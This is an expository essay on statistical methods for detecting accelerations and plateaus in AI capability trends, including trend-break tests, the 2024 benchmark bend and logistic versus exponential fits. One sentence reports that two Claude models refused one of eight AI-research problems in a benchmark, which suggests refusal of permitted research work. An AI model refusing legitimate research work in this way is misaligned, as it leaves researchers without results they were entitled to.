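Hours of human work saved are a more natural unit. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. "Twice as fast" here would mean doing the same work in half the time, but the result applies only to this task. Measuring a trend would require repeating the experiment with successive models.

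### What to fix before testing

Before looking at the newest data, a forecaster should write down the unit, the set of tasks, the treatment of cheating and the amount of computing each model may use, because each of these choices can change the slope. The logarithm of the time horizon is a reasonable unit for software work, but hours saved is a better one for claims about productivity.

The next decision is whether to use record-setting models or all models. Records show what the best systems can do, while an average over all models also reflects how many small, cheap ones companies release. Even within one company, the choice of models can change what a chart appears to show. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) demonstrated this by redrawing a chart of AECI scores with only public models and then with only one model family.

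Records can overstate progress when releases become more frequent. Suppose several equally good models come out in a quarter, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of half a doubling. On average, the highest estimate will be 0.28 doublings too high with two models and 0.71 with eight. Going from two releases a quarter to eight would therefore add nearly two months of apparent progress at the 131-day rate. The real effect is probably smaller, because estimates based on the same tests share some of their errors. Counting several versions of one underlying model as a single release reduces it further.

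Forecasters should take the start date from an outside event, such as the release of the first models trained to reason at length, rather than from the chart. A forecaster who picks 2024 because the line seems to steepen there will overstate the bend, because the same data are used to find it and to measure it. If no such event is available, the forecaster can report the slope for every plausible start date, or use a statistical test that estimates the date and corrects for having searched for it.

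## Testing whether the growth rate has changed

Once a forecaster has settled on the unit, the tasks and the models, they can test for a trend break. A line with a bend always fits the data at least as well as a straight one, so the bend is evidence of a change only if it improves the fit by more than chance would.

### One line or two

The forecaster first fits one straight line to the logarithm of the quantity, or to an index such as the ECI that already behaves like a logarithm, and then looks at where the points fall relative to the line. If the growth rate never changed, the points fall on both sides of the line in no particular order. If growth sped up partway through, the points lie above the line at both ends and below it in the middle. A slowdown produces the opposite pattern.

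For example, in September 2026 Epoch AI drew one line through the ECI scores of ten record-setting models without "reasoning" training, which makes a model work through a problem at length before it answers. GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 3.2 points above the line, and Claude 3 Opus, from February 2024, scored 2.7 points below it. Scores then rose relative to the line, with one small dip, until GPT-4.5, from February 2025, scored 2.1 points above it. Progress among these models seems to have sped up, although GPT-4 is the only one of the ten from before 2024.

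A pattern like this justifies fitting two lines, one on each side of a possible break. The lines can meet at the break, so that only the slope changes, or they can be separate, which also allows a sudden jump. Economists usually compare separate lines with a single line by means of the Chow test, whose statistic is

F = [(S1 − S2) / k] / [S2 / (n − m)]

S1 is the sum of the squared errors around one line, and S2 is the sum around two. There are n points, k parameters that may change at the break (an intercept and a slope, so k = 2), and m parameters in the two-line model (m = 4). The top of the fraction is the improvement in fit per extra parameter, and the bottom is the noise that remains. A large F means that the second line reduced the error much more than an extra line fitted to noise normally would.

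The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does a similar job by charging for each parameter:

BIC = n·ln(S/n) + p·ln n

Here S is the sum of squared errors and p is the number of parameters. Forecasters prefer the model with the lower BIC. Raising e to half the difference between two BICs gives a rough estimate of how strongly the data favour one model over the other.

Suppose a forecaster has scores for 20 models. The squared errors sum to 10.0 for one line and 6.5 for two lines with a break in the middle. The F-statistic is (3.5/2) / (6.5/16) = 4.31. If the break date was chosen in advance, F would exceed 3.63 by chance only 5% of the time, so the break is statistically significant. The BIC, where lower is better, also favours the break, at −10.50 for two lines and −7.87 for one.

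### Paying for the search

Forecasters rarely know in advance when a change might have occurred. They try every plausible date and keep the one that fits best, which makes it more likely that they find a good fit by chance. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. Tests of neighbouring dates share most of their data, so they are not independent, and the right significance threshold has to come from theory or simulation.

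*Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) corrected and refined a table of such thresholds first published in 1993. When two parameters can change and the search covers the middle 70% of the data, the highest F must exceed 5.86 to be significant at the 5% level. The table lists this threshold as 11.72 because its scale is twice F. Even without a break, the highest F exceeds 5.00 in one series out of ten.

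The 20-model example changes sides under this rule. The search also adds a parameter to the BIC, because the date is now an estimate.

| | One line | Two lines, date fixed in advance | Two lines, date found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared errors | 10.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Parameters | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| BIC | −7.87 | −10.50 | −7.50 |
| F | – | 4.31 | 4.31 |
| F needed at the 5% level | – | 3.63 | 5.86 |

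The last two columns have the same data and lines, but a forecaster could report a break only if they had named the date beforehand instead of finding it by searching.

Andrews's thresholds are also too lenient for most growth curves. They assume a long series and explanatory variables that do not trend. A chart of AI progress may have fewer than 20 points, and its explanatory variable, time, always trends. A safer method is to generate thousands of artificial series with no break, using the single fitted line and errors like the real ones, and to repeat the whole search for a break on each. The share of artificial series whose largest F statistic exceeds the real one is the chance of a false alarm.

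The correction can be large. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, searched for a break in a forecasting model of US GDP from 1960 to 2011. By Andrews's table, a result as strong as the one he found would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, but it occurred in 11% of simulated series, so the evidence for a break was no longer significant.

Hansen recommends searching for a change only between 15% and 85% of the way through the data, because estimates near the ends are misleading. The search therefore skips the newest data, which forecasters care about most. With evenly spaced points, the margin of error on a slope shrinks with the length of the stretch to the power 1.5, so a slope measured over six months is eight times as uncertain as one measured over two years. A real acceleration may be well under way before any careful test can confirm it.

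### Errors that carry over

All these thresholds assume that each point's error is independent of the one before, but errors in technology data often carry over from one point to the next. An AI company may build several releases on one unusually strong base model, and all of them will score above the trend. A run of high points followed by a run of low ones looks like a change of slope, even if the underlying rate hasn't changed.

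Suppose half of each error carries over to the next point. In a long series, this triples the variance of the estimated slopes, so an F computed as if the errors were independent is about three times too high. Corrected for this, the F of 4.31 in the example would be about 1.4. Twenty such points hold roughly as much information about the trend as seven independent ones.

In the extreme case, errors never fade. Each year's growth varies randomly around a constant average, and an unusually good year raises the level permanently. The series wanders away from any straight line, and a search will nearly always find a date that seems to divide it into two trends. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, lists tests that distinguish this wandering from a broken trend as one of the field's three main advances over the previous fifteen years.

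When errors carry over from one point to the next, forecasters can estimate the correlation between neighbouring errors and widen the margins to match. They can also count several versions of one base model as a single point. But correcting too much can hide a break. A single line fitted across a large break leaves long runs of errors, and forecasters who correct carelessly will treat those runs as noise. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) describes simulations in which one common version of the test became less likely to detect a break as the break got bigger.

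### The bend of 2024

Ho and colleagues ran a search of this kind on the capability scores behind the ECI. They fitted a line with one bend to the leading models' scores and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend was more than twice the slope before it. The best-fitting date for the bend was April 2024. Growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95 after rounding, just below the threshold.

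The near miss means little, because the rule uses only the best estimate of the ratio and not its margin of error. The simulations are more informative. Ho and colleagues created artificial models whose progress suddenly doubled in speed, and the method detected the change within two to three months at a realistic level of noise. Raising the noise from half to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

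This speed came with frequent false alarms. In artificial data with no acceleration, the method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. At that average rate, if a real doubling were under way in one case out of ten and the method always caught it, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be real. The simulated errors were independent of one another, so the false-alarm rate could be higher for actual models. Ho and colleagues call the method *ad hoc* and recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation.

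Epoch AI later made a more careful estimate, using 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025. It fitted two lines joined at each of 5,000 possible dates and kept the date with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The ECI rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it. The BIC was 50.4 for a single straight line and 47.0 for the bent line, counting the date as a parameter. The data are therefore between five and six times as likely under the bent line as under the straight one. Someone who had thought a bend a quarter as likely as a straight line would now consider it slightly more likely.

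The published scores also allow a rough Chow test. They imply that adding the bend reduces the squared error by about 42%, which gives an F of about 10 for one extra slope. Andrews's threshold for a search this wide is 9.1, so the bend passes narrowly. It might not pass a test based on simulated series, because there are only 17 points and their margins of error are wide.

Epoch AI also resampled its models with replacement 2,000 times and refitted the lines each time. The bent line had the better BIC in about 80% of the samples. The slope ratio had a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1, so if this model is right, the growth rate almost certainly rose, but it could have risen modestly or tripled. The date of the change was even less certain, with an interval from March 2023 to August 2024.

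METR's time horizons also suggest a bend around the same period, but its date is uncertain. In one public reanalysis, an analyst fitted a bent line to the logarithm of the horizon for record-setting models, and it had a better BIC than a straight line. The analyst then refitted the bent line several thousand times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models. Half of the estimated dates for the bend fell between late February and early May 2024, but the earliest 5% were at or before the start of 2023. Epoch AI searched METR's data for a bend and placed it in October 2024, with an acceleration of only 40%.

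The tight cluster in spring 2024 is less reassuring than it looks because each reduced sample keeps four-fifths of the original models, so the samples differ from one another much less than independent records would. For a simple average, this procedure gives a spread only half as wide as the true margin of error. It probably understates the uncertainty in the break date too, though by a different factor.

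### Predicting later data

The last step is to test the bend on data that was not used to find it. A curve that has fitted the noise will predict that data badly, so the test guards against overly elaborate curves without counting parameters.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves in this way, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola. For the ECI, the researchers fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions were from the later scores. They then added the next model and repeated the process. They had decided in advance to judge the curves by their errors over the following six months.

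They applied the test to four measures:

| Measure | Sign of acceleration | Curve that predicted best |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Yes | Separate lines for reasoning and other models |
| Logarithm of METR's time horizon | Yes | Separate lines for reasoning and other models |
| Index of mathematics benchmarks | Yes | Separate lines for reasoning and other models |
| WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark | No | One straight line |

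On the three measures that accelerated, reasoning models started higher than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted each measure almost as well, so the comparison is much stronger evidence that growth sped up than that it followed any particular curve.

The three measures that show an acceleration also overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. The ECI includes some of the same mathematics benchmarks as the mathematics index, and all three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers and companies can easily train models to do better. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a situation that recent training has not targeted. Its straight line could mean that the acceleration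 was confined to certain skills, but the test could also easily have missed a bend, because the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

The check is also limited because, although each curve had to predict scores it had not been fitted to, the researchers already knew those scores when they chose the eight curves. In particular, the idea of separating reasoning models from the rest came after people had noticed the bend. A completely independent test requires models released after the analysis.

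Some of those models now exist. Epoch AI fitted its bent line to data up to December 2025, when GPT-5.2 Pro held the record in the current version of the index with 155.1 points. Claude Fable 5 raised the record to 162.5 in June 2026, a gain of 7.4 points in 180 days. The faster rate of 15.5 points a year would have produced a gain of 7.6 points in that time, and the old rate of 8.3 points a year would have produced 4.1.

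The result is less impressive if the test ends on 1 September 2026 instead. No model in the data had beaten Fable 5 by then, so the gain was still 7.4 points, while the faster rate would have produced 11.2 and the old rate 6.0. Measuring from one record to the next is fairer, because Epoch AI fitted the line to record-setting models on their release dates, but a forecaster should choose the end date before looking at the results.

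### A change of slope or a jump?

The 2024 bend has two main interpretations. The whole frontier of AI may have begun to improve faster around April 2024. Alternatively, reasoning models, which arrived in September 2024, may follow a separate trend line that started higher and rose faster, while other models kept improving at their old rate. The table uses Epoch AI's two sets of ECI estimates.

| | Change of slope | Separate line for reasoning models |
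|---|---|---|
| Date | About April 2024 | September 2024 |
| Points a year, slower line | 8.3 | 6 |
| Points a year, faster line | 15.5 | 14 |
| Jump at the break | None | About 4.7 points |
| Models without reasoning, after the break | Speed up too | Continue at 6 points a year |
| Skills that reasoning does not help | May speed up too | Show no bend |

A jump can be mistaken for a steeper slope. A five-point jump in the middle of a two-year record adds 3.75 points a year to the slope of a line fitted to the whole record. Fitting the line only to data from after the jump removes that extra slope.

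Future records will do little to distinguish the two readings. Projections from the same starting point at the two rates are only about 1.5 points apart after a year, while Epoch AI's 90% interval for a single new record is about eight points wide. Models without reasoning are more useful for this test, because the two readings lead to quite different predictions about them.

The errors around Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models count against the idea that these models kept improving at their old rate. A line through the nine record-setters from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-4.5 a year later rises by almost 11 points a year. The estimate of 6 points a year depends on including GPT-4, which no other non-reasoning model clearly surpassed for about a year. Without GPT-4, reasoning models improved only about 1.3 times as fast as non-reasoning models. Starting in February 2024 makes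 the non-reasoning models' growth look faster, because it leaves out the slow period just before. But several of the models in this faster run came out before the first reasoning model, so reasoning cannot have been the whole cause of the bend.

There is also good evidence for a jump. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and, less than four weeks later, DeepSeek-R1, which is V3 trained to reason. Epoch AI scores V3 at 133.1 and R1 at 139.7. Alibaba, another Chinese company, released two versions of its Qwen3-235B model on the same day in July 2025. The version that reasons scored 144.8, and the one that answers directly scored 139.0.

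The gap was 6.6 points in the first pair and 5.7 in the second. If reasoning models had been improving faster, as the separate lines imply, the gap should have grown from about 7.5 points in January 2025 to more than 11 by July. Two pairs are too few to decide between the two readings, especially since each score has a margin of error of a few points and neither Qwen model held the record. They best fit a combination of the two, in which progress had already sped up in early 2024 and reasoning then added a jump of about six points.

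Forecasts depend on how much of the 2024 rise was a one-time jump and how much was a change in slope. Treating the whole rise as a change in slope projects some of the one-time gain into every future year. A forecaster who treats it all as a jump will expect too little from models that do not reason, and will conclude too quickly that progress depends on finding another method like reasoning.

### A break in December 2025

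A more recent break is much sharper and shows how much the choice of measure can affect the result. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models design experiments and learn from the results. The test has eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each attempt had a budget of 40 hours on one GPU, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 refused one of the problems, so their results cover only seven.

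The main measure is the compute multiplier. If a model needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score that took the best human expert 40 hours, its multiplier is 2. Among 17 frontier models released since 2023, a single straight line on a logarithmic scale explained 82% of the variation in multipliers. But the multipliers tended to lie above the line at both ends and below it in the middle, as they would if growth were accelerating.

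Jaffe and Sherburn then ran the Chow test at every release date that left at least three models on each side. The largest F was 26.5, at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. Because testing many dates makes a large F more likely by chance, they repeated the search on 3,000 artificial series built from the single line and its errors. Fewer than one in a thousand gave an F that high. Separate lines before and after that date explained 96% of the variation. The multiplier doubled every 14 months before the break and every three months after it, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months for the later figure.

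The researchers repeated the search for the break date in each of 1,000 random redraws of the tasks and runs, so the interval includes uncertainty about the date. The release of GPT-5.2 was the best date in 48% of the redraws and the release of GPT-5.4 in 20%. Most of the other dates were nearby releases. Removing the two newest models weakened the evidence more than any other change the researchers tried, but 82% of redraws still showed a break.

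The same runs showed no significant break on a second measure, which compares a model's final score with the expert's and ignores how much computing the model used. The strongest candidate for a break was again GPT-5.2, with an F of 7.2. That is above the 5.86 threshold in Andrews's published table, so a forecaster who relied on the table would have reported a second break. But 12% of the artificial series reached an F at least that high by chance, and Jaffe and Sherburn kept a single trend line with a doubling time of 14.6 months.

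The two measures can disagree because scores rise more slowly as a run goes on. Suppose the expert reaches 95% of the final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 for the last 5%. A model that ends at 95% has a compute multiplier of 0.5, because the expert got there in half the time. A model that ends at 100% has a multiplier of 1, so a gain of about 5% in the final score doubles the multiplier. As models approach the expert's level, steady improvement in scores can therefore appear as a sudden acceleration in the compute multiplier. The acceleration could still matter, because computing time adds to the cost of research, but it is not evidence that the models' best results began to improve faster.

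The test for the main measure also assumes that one model's error does not carry over to the next, because the artificial series put the errors in random order. This assumption is doubtful because five of the eleven models from GPT-5.2 onwards are successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, and a strength or weakness in one may well persist in the next. If half of each error carried over, an F of 26.5 would be equivalent to about 9, much closer to the 7.2 that was not significant.

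### Signs of a false break

The easiest warning sign to check for is a break that depends on one or two points. The forecaster can remove each model in turn, then the two newest together, repeating the whole search each time. If the date of the break moves by a year or the slope ratio falls close to 1, the data do not support a forecast based on the new slope. The first point is as suspect as the last, because a high score at the start can make the early trend look slow, as GPT-4's does among models without reasoning.

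A best break date at the edge of the search range is another bad sign. It often means the second line is following a few unusual points, in which case widening the range will move the break to the new edge. A real break usually produces a clear peak in F inside the range.

Some breaks come from the way researchers collected the data. If a bend coincides with a new set of tasks, such as METR's revision of January 2026, it may disappear once researchers test older models on the new tasks. More frequent releases can also create a bend, because they inflate the record and put more points into the recent period. Epoch AI guarded against this by interpolating the record day by day, so that months with many releases didn't count more than months with few, and its conclusions held.

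Forecasters should also be wary of a break that shows up on only one scale or one kind of task. It may be real, but they should limit their claims to that scale or kind of task. For example, the December 2025 break supports a claim about how efficiently models use computing in short, easily scored experiments, and the 2024 bend supports a claim about programming and mathematics.

Most false breaks eventually become apparent as new data arrive. As models accumulate after a real break, the estimated slope ratio should settle and its margin of error should shrink. If the break is false, the ratio tends to drift back towards 1 because the lucky run that created the apparent break ends. For the 2024 bend in the ECI, the estimate was 1.95 in Ho and colleagues' data, 1.85 with data to December 2025, and about 2.2 for the separate lines with data to September 2026. These estimates share most of their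 early data and do not all measure the same thing, but they show no drift back towards 1. The break at GPT-5.2 was less than a year old when Jaffe and Sherburn measured it, which is too recent for this check.

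## Telling the start of a plateau from continued growth

The tests for a trend break can detect slowdowns as well as accelerations, but they need data from both sides of the break. Forecasters usually want to detect a plateau earlier, while the curve is still climbing. At that stage, a logistic curve and an exponential look almost the same.

### Why early data can't settle it

Far below its ceiling K, the logistic curve y = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t0))) nearly equals the exponential K·e^(r(t − t0)). Dividing the first by the second gives

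logistic / exponential = 1 − y/K

A logistic curve falls below its matching exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 10% of the ceiling it is 10% below the exponential, and at half the ceiling it is 50% below. Its growth rate drops by the same percentage.

A 10% gap would be visible in a count of transistors, but not in a time horizon. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, six of the seven estimates in its published comparison moved by more than 10%. The gap then widens quickly, because a logistic curve that initially doubles every four months climbs from 10% of its ceiling to 50% in about 13 months.

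The height of the ceiling is even harder to estimate. METR says it did not fit a logistic curve to time horizons partly because, with data from only the left side of the curve, small differences can yield "wildly different asymptotes". For example, *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) fits one logistic curve to world population from 1900 to 2009 and another to world population from the year 0 to 2000. The first levels off below 10 billion people and the second at 1,750 billion.

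### Modis's factor of ten

Modis used the gap between the two curves to argue against Kurzweil. He agreed that an exponential has no knee, so he looked for the point where a logistic curve visibly diverges from its exponential. He thought most readers would accept a 15% difference as visible. The exponential is 15% above the logistic when the logistic has reached 13% of its ceiling, so the logistic can still grow seven- to eightfold.

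He also argued that the knee can't come much earlier. He wrote that a process below 10% of its final size cannot seriously affect society, just as a tree seedling is still vulnerable to rabbits. In his three examples (US oil production, transistors per chip and world population), he placed the knee at between 7% and 13% of the ceiling. Growth from the knee to the ceiling would then be at most 14-fold, which he considered too little for a singularity.

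The first half of the argument is sound for a curve that has visibly bent. But if a curve has not bent yet, the algebra gives only a minimum for the growth that remains. The level must be below about 13% of the ceiling, so at least a sevenfold increase remains, and possibly a millionfold one. The maximum depends entirely on the seedling comparison, and transistor counts contradict it. Personal computers had already changed office work by 1993, when Intel's first Pentium had 3.1 million transistors. Intel's Poulson chip, launched in 2012, had 3.1 billion.

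Modis also made forecasts, which later events have tested.

| Forecast in 2012 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Transistors per processor would level off by the late 2020s, at no more than eight times the current number | Apple's M3 Max of 2023 had 92 billion, about 30 times as many as Poulson |
| Internet use had peaked at 72% of Americans, and would reach 33% outside the US and the EU in ten years | By the early 2020s it was above 90% in the US and around 60% outside the US and the EU |
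| US economic growth would slow progressively from 2013 | Real output grew by about 2.4% a year in 2012–2024, compared with 1.8% in 2000–2012 |
| Windows XP was the longest-lived version of Windows, and later versions would have shorter lives | Windows 10 lasted six years before Windows 11 replaced it, longer than XP had lasted |

The comparisons are imperfect because the M3 Max includes a graphics processor, which Poulson did not, and the 2008 financial crisis lowers the earlier figure for economic growth. Even so, all four forecasts put the slowdown too early. Modis did expect new S-curves to follow the old ones, but only after a lull that he thought would last about 20 years for chips and operating systems.

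His oil example also failed later. Cumulative US production had followed a logistic "rather closely", and yearly output fell after 1970, as the curve implied. Then fracking more than doubled yearly output between 2011 and 2024, taking it well past the 1970 peak.

One of his earlier forecasts did much better. He predicted from data up to 1988 that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of US deaths in the 1990s, while others feared far worse. Deaths followed his curve until 1995, then declined as treatment improved. AIDS already caused close to 1% of deaths by 1988, so his data covered at least a third of the climb, compared with an eighth, by his own estimate, for transistors.

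### Plotting growth rate against level

Forecasters can look for a plateau better by plotting the growth rate against the level than by plotting the level against time. For each interval, they divide the change in the natural logarithm of the level by the number of years, and plot the result against the average level in that interval. Exponential growth gives a flat line, logistic growth gives a straight line that falls from r to zero at the ceiling, and superexponential growth gives a rising line.

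A plot of growth rate against level shows a slowdown without requiring a guess about the ceiling. It also shows how loosely the data may constrain that ceiling. Suppose the growth rate is 0.35 when the level is 10, and 0.30 when the level is 20. A straight line through those points reaches zero growth at a level of 80, which is the estimated ceiling. A second reading of 0.32 would put the ceiling at 127, and a reading of 0.28 would put it at 60.

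The assumed shape of the curve matters even more. On a Gompertz curve, another common S-curve, the growth rate falls by the same amount with each doubling of the level. The rate fell by 0.05 over the one doubling between the original two readings, so growth would end after six more doublings, at a level of 1,280 instead of 80.

Measurement error is the main practical difficulty. If each measured level has an independent error of 10%, a growth rate measured over one year has an error of about 0.14. A logistic with an initial growth rate of 0.35 has slowed by only 0.035 when it reaches 10% of its ceiling. Measuring growth over four years reduces the error to 0.035, which is still as large as the slowdown. The plot is most useful when the errors are small or the curve has already risen a good part of the way to its ceiling.

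### Processor clock speeds

Clock speed is a good test case because it has almost no measurement error and its growth certainly slowed. Clock speed is the number of ticks per second that pace a processor's work, measured in megahertz (MHz, millions) or gigahertz (GHz, billions). The table tracks the clock speed of Intel's fastest PC processors.

| Period | Top clock speed | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
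| March 1993 – March 2000 | 66 MHz to 1 GHz | 48% |
| March 2000 – August 2001 | 1 to 2 GHz | 60% |
| August 2001 – November 2002 | 2 to 3.06 GHz | 42% |
| November 2002 – November 2004 | 3.06 to 3.8 GHz | 11% |
| November 2004 – March 2024 | 3.8 to 6.2 GHz (in short bursts) | 2.6% |

The cause was heat. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had shown that if engineers shrink transistors and lower their voltage in the same proportion, they can fit more transistors in the same area and run them faster without producing more heat, a result now called Dennard scaling. A transistor's power use is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), times the square of the voltage, times the clock speed. If every length shrinks to 0.7 of its former size, capacitance and voltage also fall to 0.7, and the clock can run about 1.4 times as fast. Power per transistor then falls to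 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or about half, and twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the chip's total power stays about the same.

Dennard scaling ended when manufacturers could no longer lower the voltage. Transistors leak a little current even when they are off, and lowering the voltage at which they switch on by a tenth of a volt raises the leakage roughly tenfold. By the early 2000s, leakage accounted for a large part of a chip's power use. With the voltage fixed, shrinking a transistor to 0.7 times its capacitance and running it 1.4 times as fast leaves its power use roughly unchanged (0.7 × 1 × 1.4), so a chip with twice as many transistors produces twice as much heat. Manufacturers could keep adding transistors or keep raising the clock speed, but doing both produced more heat than they could remove.

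Clock speed leveled off more abruptly than a logistic curve would. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 4 GHz would have been slowing since the 1990s and growing by only about 21% a year at 2 GHz. Actual clock speed grew fastest between 1 and 2 GHz and was still growing at 42% a year just before it slowed. Forecasters could not have seen the plateau coming from a plot of growth rate against clock speed, because the growth rate stayed roughly flat until about 3 GHz and then dropped.

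The data also did not show the plateau as soon as it began. In November 2004, two years into the slowdown, the top clock speed of Intel's chips was about 40% below the 1993–2000 trend. But it had been just as far below in the spring of 1997, after 18 months at 200 MHz, and the next chip, at 300 MHz, had closed most of that gap. The shortfall became clearly larger than the earlier one only in 2005, when the record was still 3.8 GHz, and it reached about 60% by the end of that year.

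Engineers knew sooner because they understood the cause. In 2001 Patrick Gelsinger, then a senior Intel executive, warned that if trends continued, chips would soon produce as much heat per unit area as a nuclear reactor. Intel canceled its planned 4 GHz Pentium 4 in October 2004 and began selling processors with two cores, or processing units, the next year.

Other measures of computing kept growing. The Pentium 4 chips of 2004 had 125 million transistors and the M3 Max has 92 billion, a doubling about every two years. Intel's Core 2 processors of 2006 ran at under 3 GHz but outperformed the 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 because they did more work per tick. Graphics processors improved by doing many calculations at once. The price of computation also kept falling, though more slowly, as Coyle and Hampton found. A forecaster who measured progress by clock speed would have concluded that growth in computing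 had ended, when only one of its several sources had.

### A logistic curve for AI time horizons

In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, by Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania, argued that AI might already be past its inflection point. The paper fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025. METR had also fitted a logistic curve, but found an inflection point far in the future.

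The paper gives no ceiling, but readers can calculate one because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's estimates on its old task suite put OpenAI's o3 at 94 minutes in April 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 at 109 minutes in July. The curve must therefore have been at 100 to 110 minutes at its inflection point in early June, which puts its ceiling between 200 and 220 minutes, or about three and a half hours. The table compares later measurements with a ceiling of 210 minutes.

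| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Horizon relative to ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (last in the fit) | November 2025 | 2.9 hours | 1.4–6.9 hours | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8–20.4 hours | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 3.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 8.5–55 hours | 5.0 |

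The preprint's 15 models do not include Opus 4.5, although METR had published its horizon estimate seven weeks before the preprint's date. That estimate was above the ceiling, but METR's wide interval also includes values below the ceiling. Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence against the ceiling, because even the lower end of its interval is about 50% above it (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

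Both of the newest measurements come from METR's revised suite, which raised o3's measured horizon by 29% and GPT-5's by 55%, so a fair ceiling might be as high as five and a half hours. The whole interval for Mythos Preview is above that too. Its horizon is too long for the suite to measure precisely, but any figure above six hours would exceed that ceiling.

The exponential forecasts were also too low. Extrapolating from the revised figure of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 gives a horizon of 8.6 hours in early April 2026 using METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, or about 11 hours using the doubling time since 2023 of 131 days. Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast in January that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she considered that much too conservative.

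### How the fit produced a plateau

Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to horizons in minutes, whereas METR fits its trend to the logarithms of the horizons. An error of 20% is about one minute for the first GPT-4, whose horizon is 5.4 minutes, and 35 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The fit in minutes squares these errors, so the second counts about a thousand times as much as the first. The last few models therefore determine the shape of the curve, and their horizons also have the widest margins of error in minutes.

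The choice of scale also affected the comparison of fits. The logistic had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But the researchers fitted the logistic to minimise errors in minutes, while METR fitted its exponential to minimise errors in the logarithm of minutes. An exponential fitted to METR's estimates in minutes has an error below 100, so most of the logistic's advantage disappears. The remaining advantage comes largely from misses of around 15 minutes on a few recent models. By comparison, METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs from 81 to 411 minutes.

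The researchers also judged every curve on the data they had used to fit it. The logistic has three parameters and the exponential two, and the extra parameter lets the logistic fit a chance dip at the end of the record. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems and describe the comparison as unfair. They say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and that continued exponential growth is also plausible.

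A plot of growth rate against level shows how much depended on the end of the record. These rates use METR's old-suite estimates.

| Interval | Horizon, minutes | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9 to 56 | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 | 56 to 138 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 138 to 173 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 138 to 289 | 2.5 |

Based on the first three rows, the growth rate seems to be heading for zero at about 200 minutes, close to the ceiling of the fitted curve. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 five days after OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Replacing the third row with the fourth makes the growth rate roughly constant, so the data no longer show a plateau.

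After these measurements, *Position*, the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, still states in its abstract that the inflection point has passed.

### Two S-curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with more of an explanation behind it. They treat a model's horizon as the product of its basic ability and a boost from reasoning:

horizon = γ1 · base · (1 + γ2 · reasoning)

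"Base" and "reasoning" are each S-curves in time, and γ1 and γ2 set their weights. The reasoning term is zero for models that do not reason. The researchers multiply the base and reasoning terms because reasoning is of little use without a strong base model but greatly improves one. In their account, base models grew exponentially and then slowed, while reasoning arrived in September 2024 and kept the total rising.

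The fitted base curve has its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then levels off. This plateau comes later than the one the single logistic implies, and the measurements of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview do not directly refute it.

The evidence for it is weak, however. The model had a mean squared error of 204, compared with 2,875 for a version with two exponentials in place of the S-curves, but this gap is little evidence that S-curves are the right shape. The two-exponential version becomes a single exponential when γ2 is zero, so it should be able to do at least as well as METR's single exponential, which had an error of 340. Its error was much higher because the researchers fitted it to success on individual tasks and then judged it on horizons in minutes.

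Base models also kept improving after their supposed inflection point. On Epoch AI's index, the version of Qwen3-235B that answers directly scored 5.9 points higher in July 2025 than DeepSeek-V3 had in December 2024. A plateau in reasoning since mid-2026 is harder to check, because METR's older tasks can no longer measure the best models. But Kinniment and colleagues concluded in November 2026 that the abilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly.

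### The theorem about staggered S-curves

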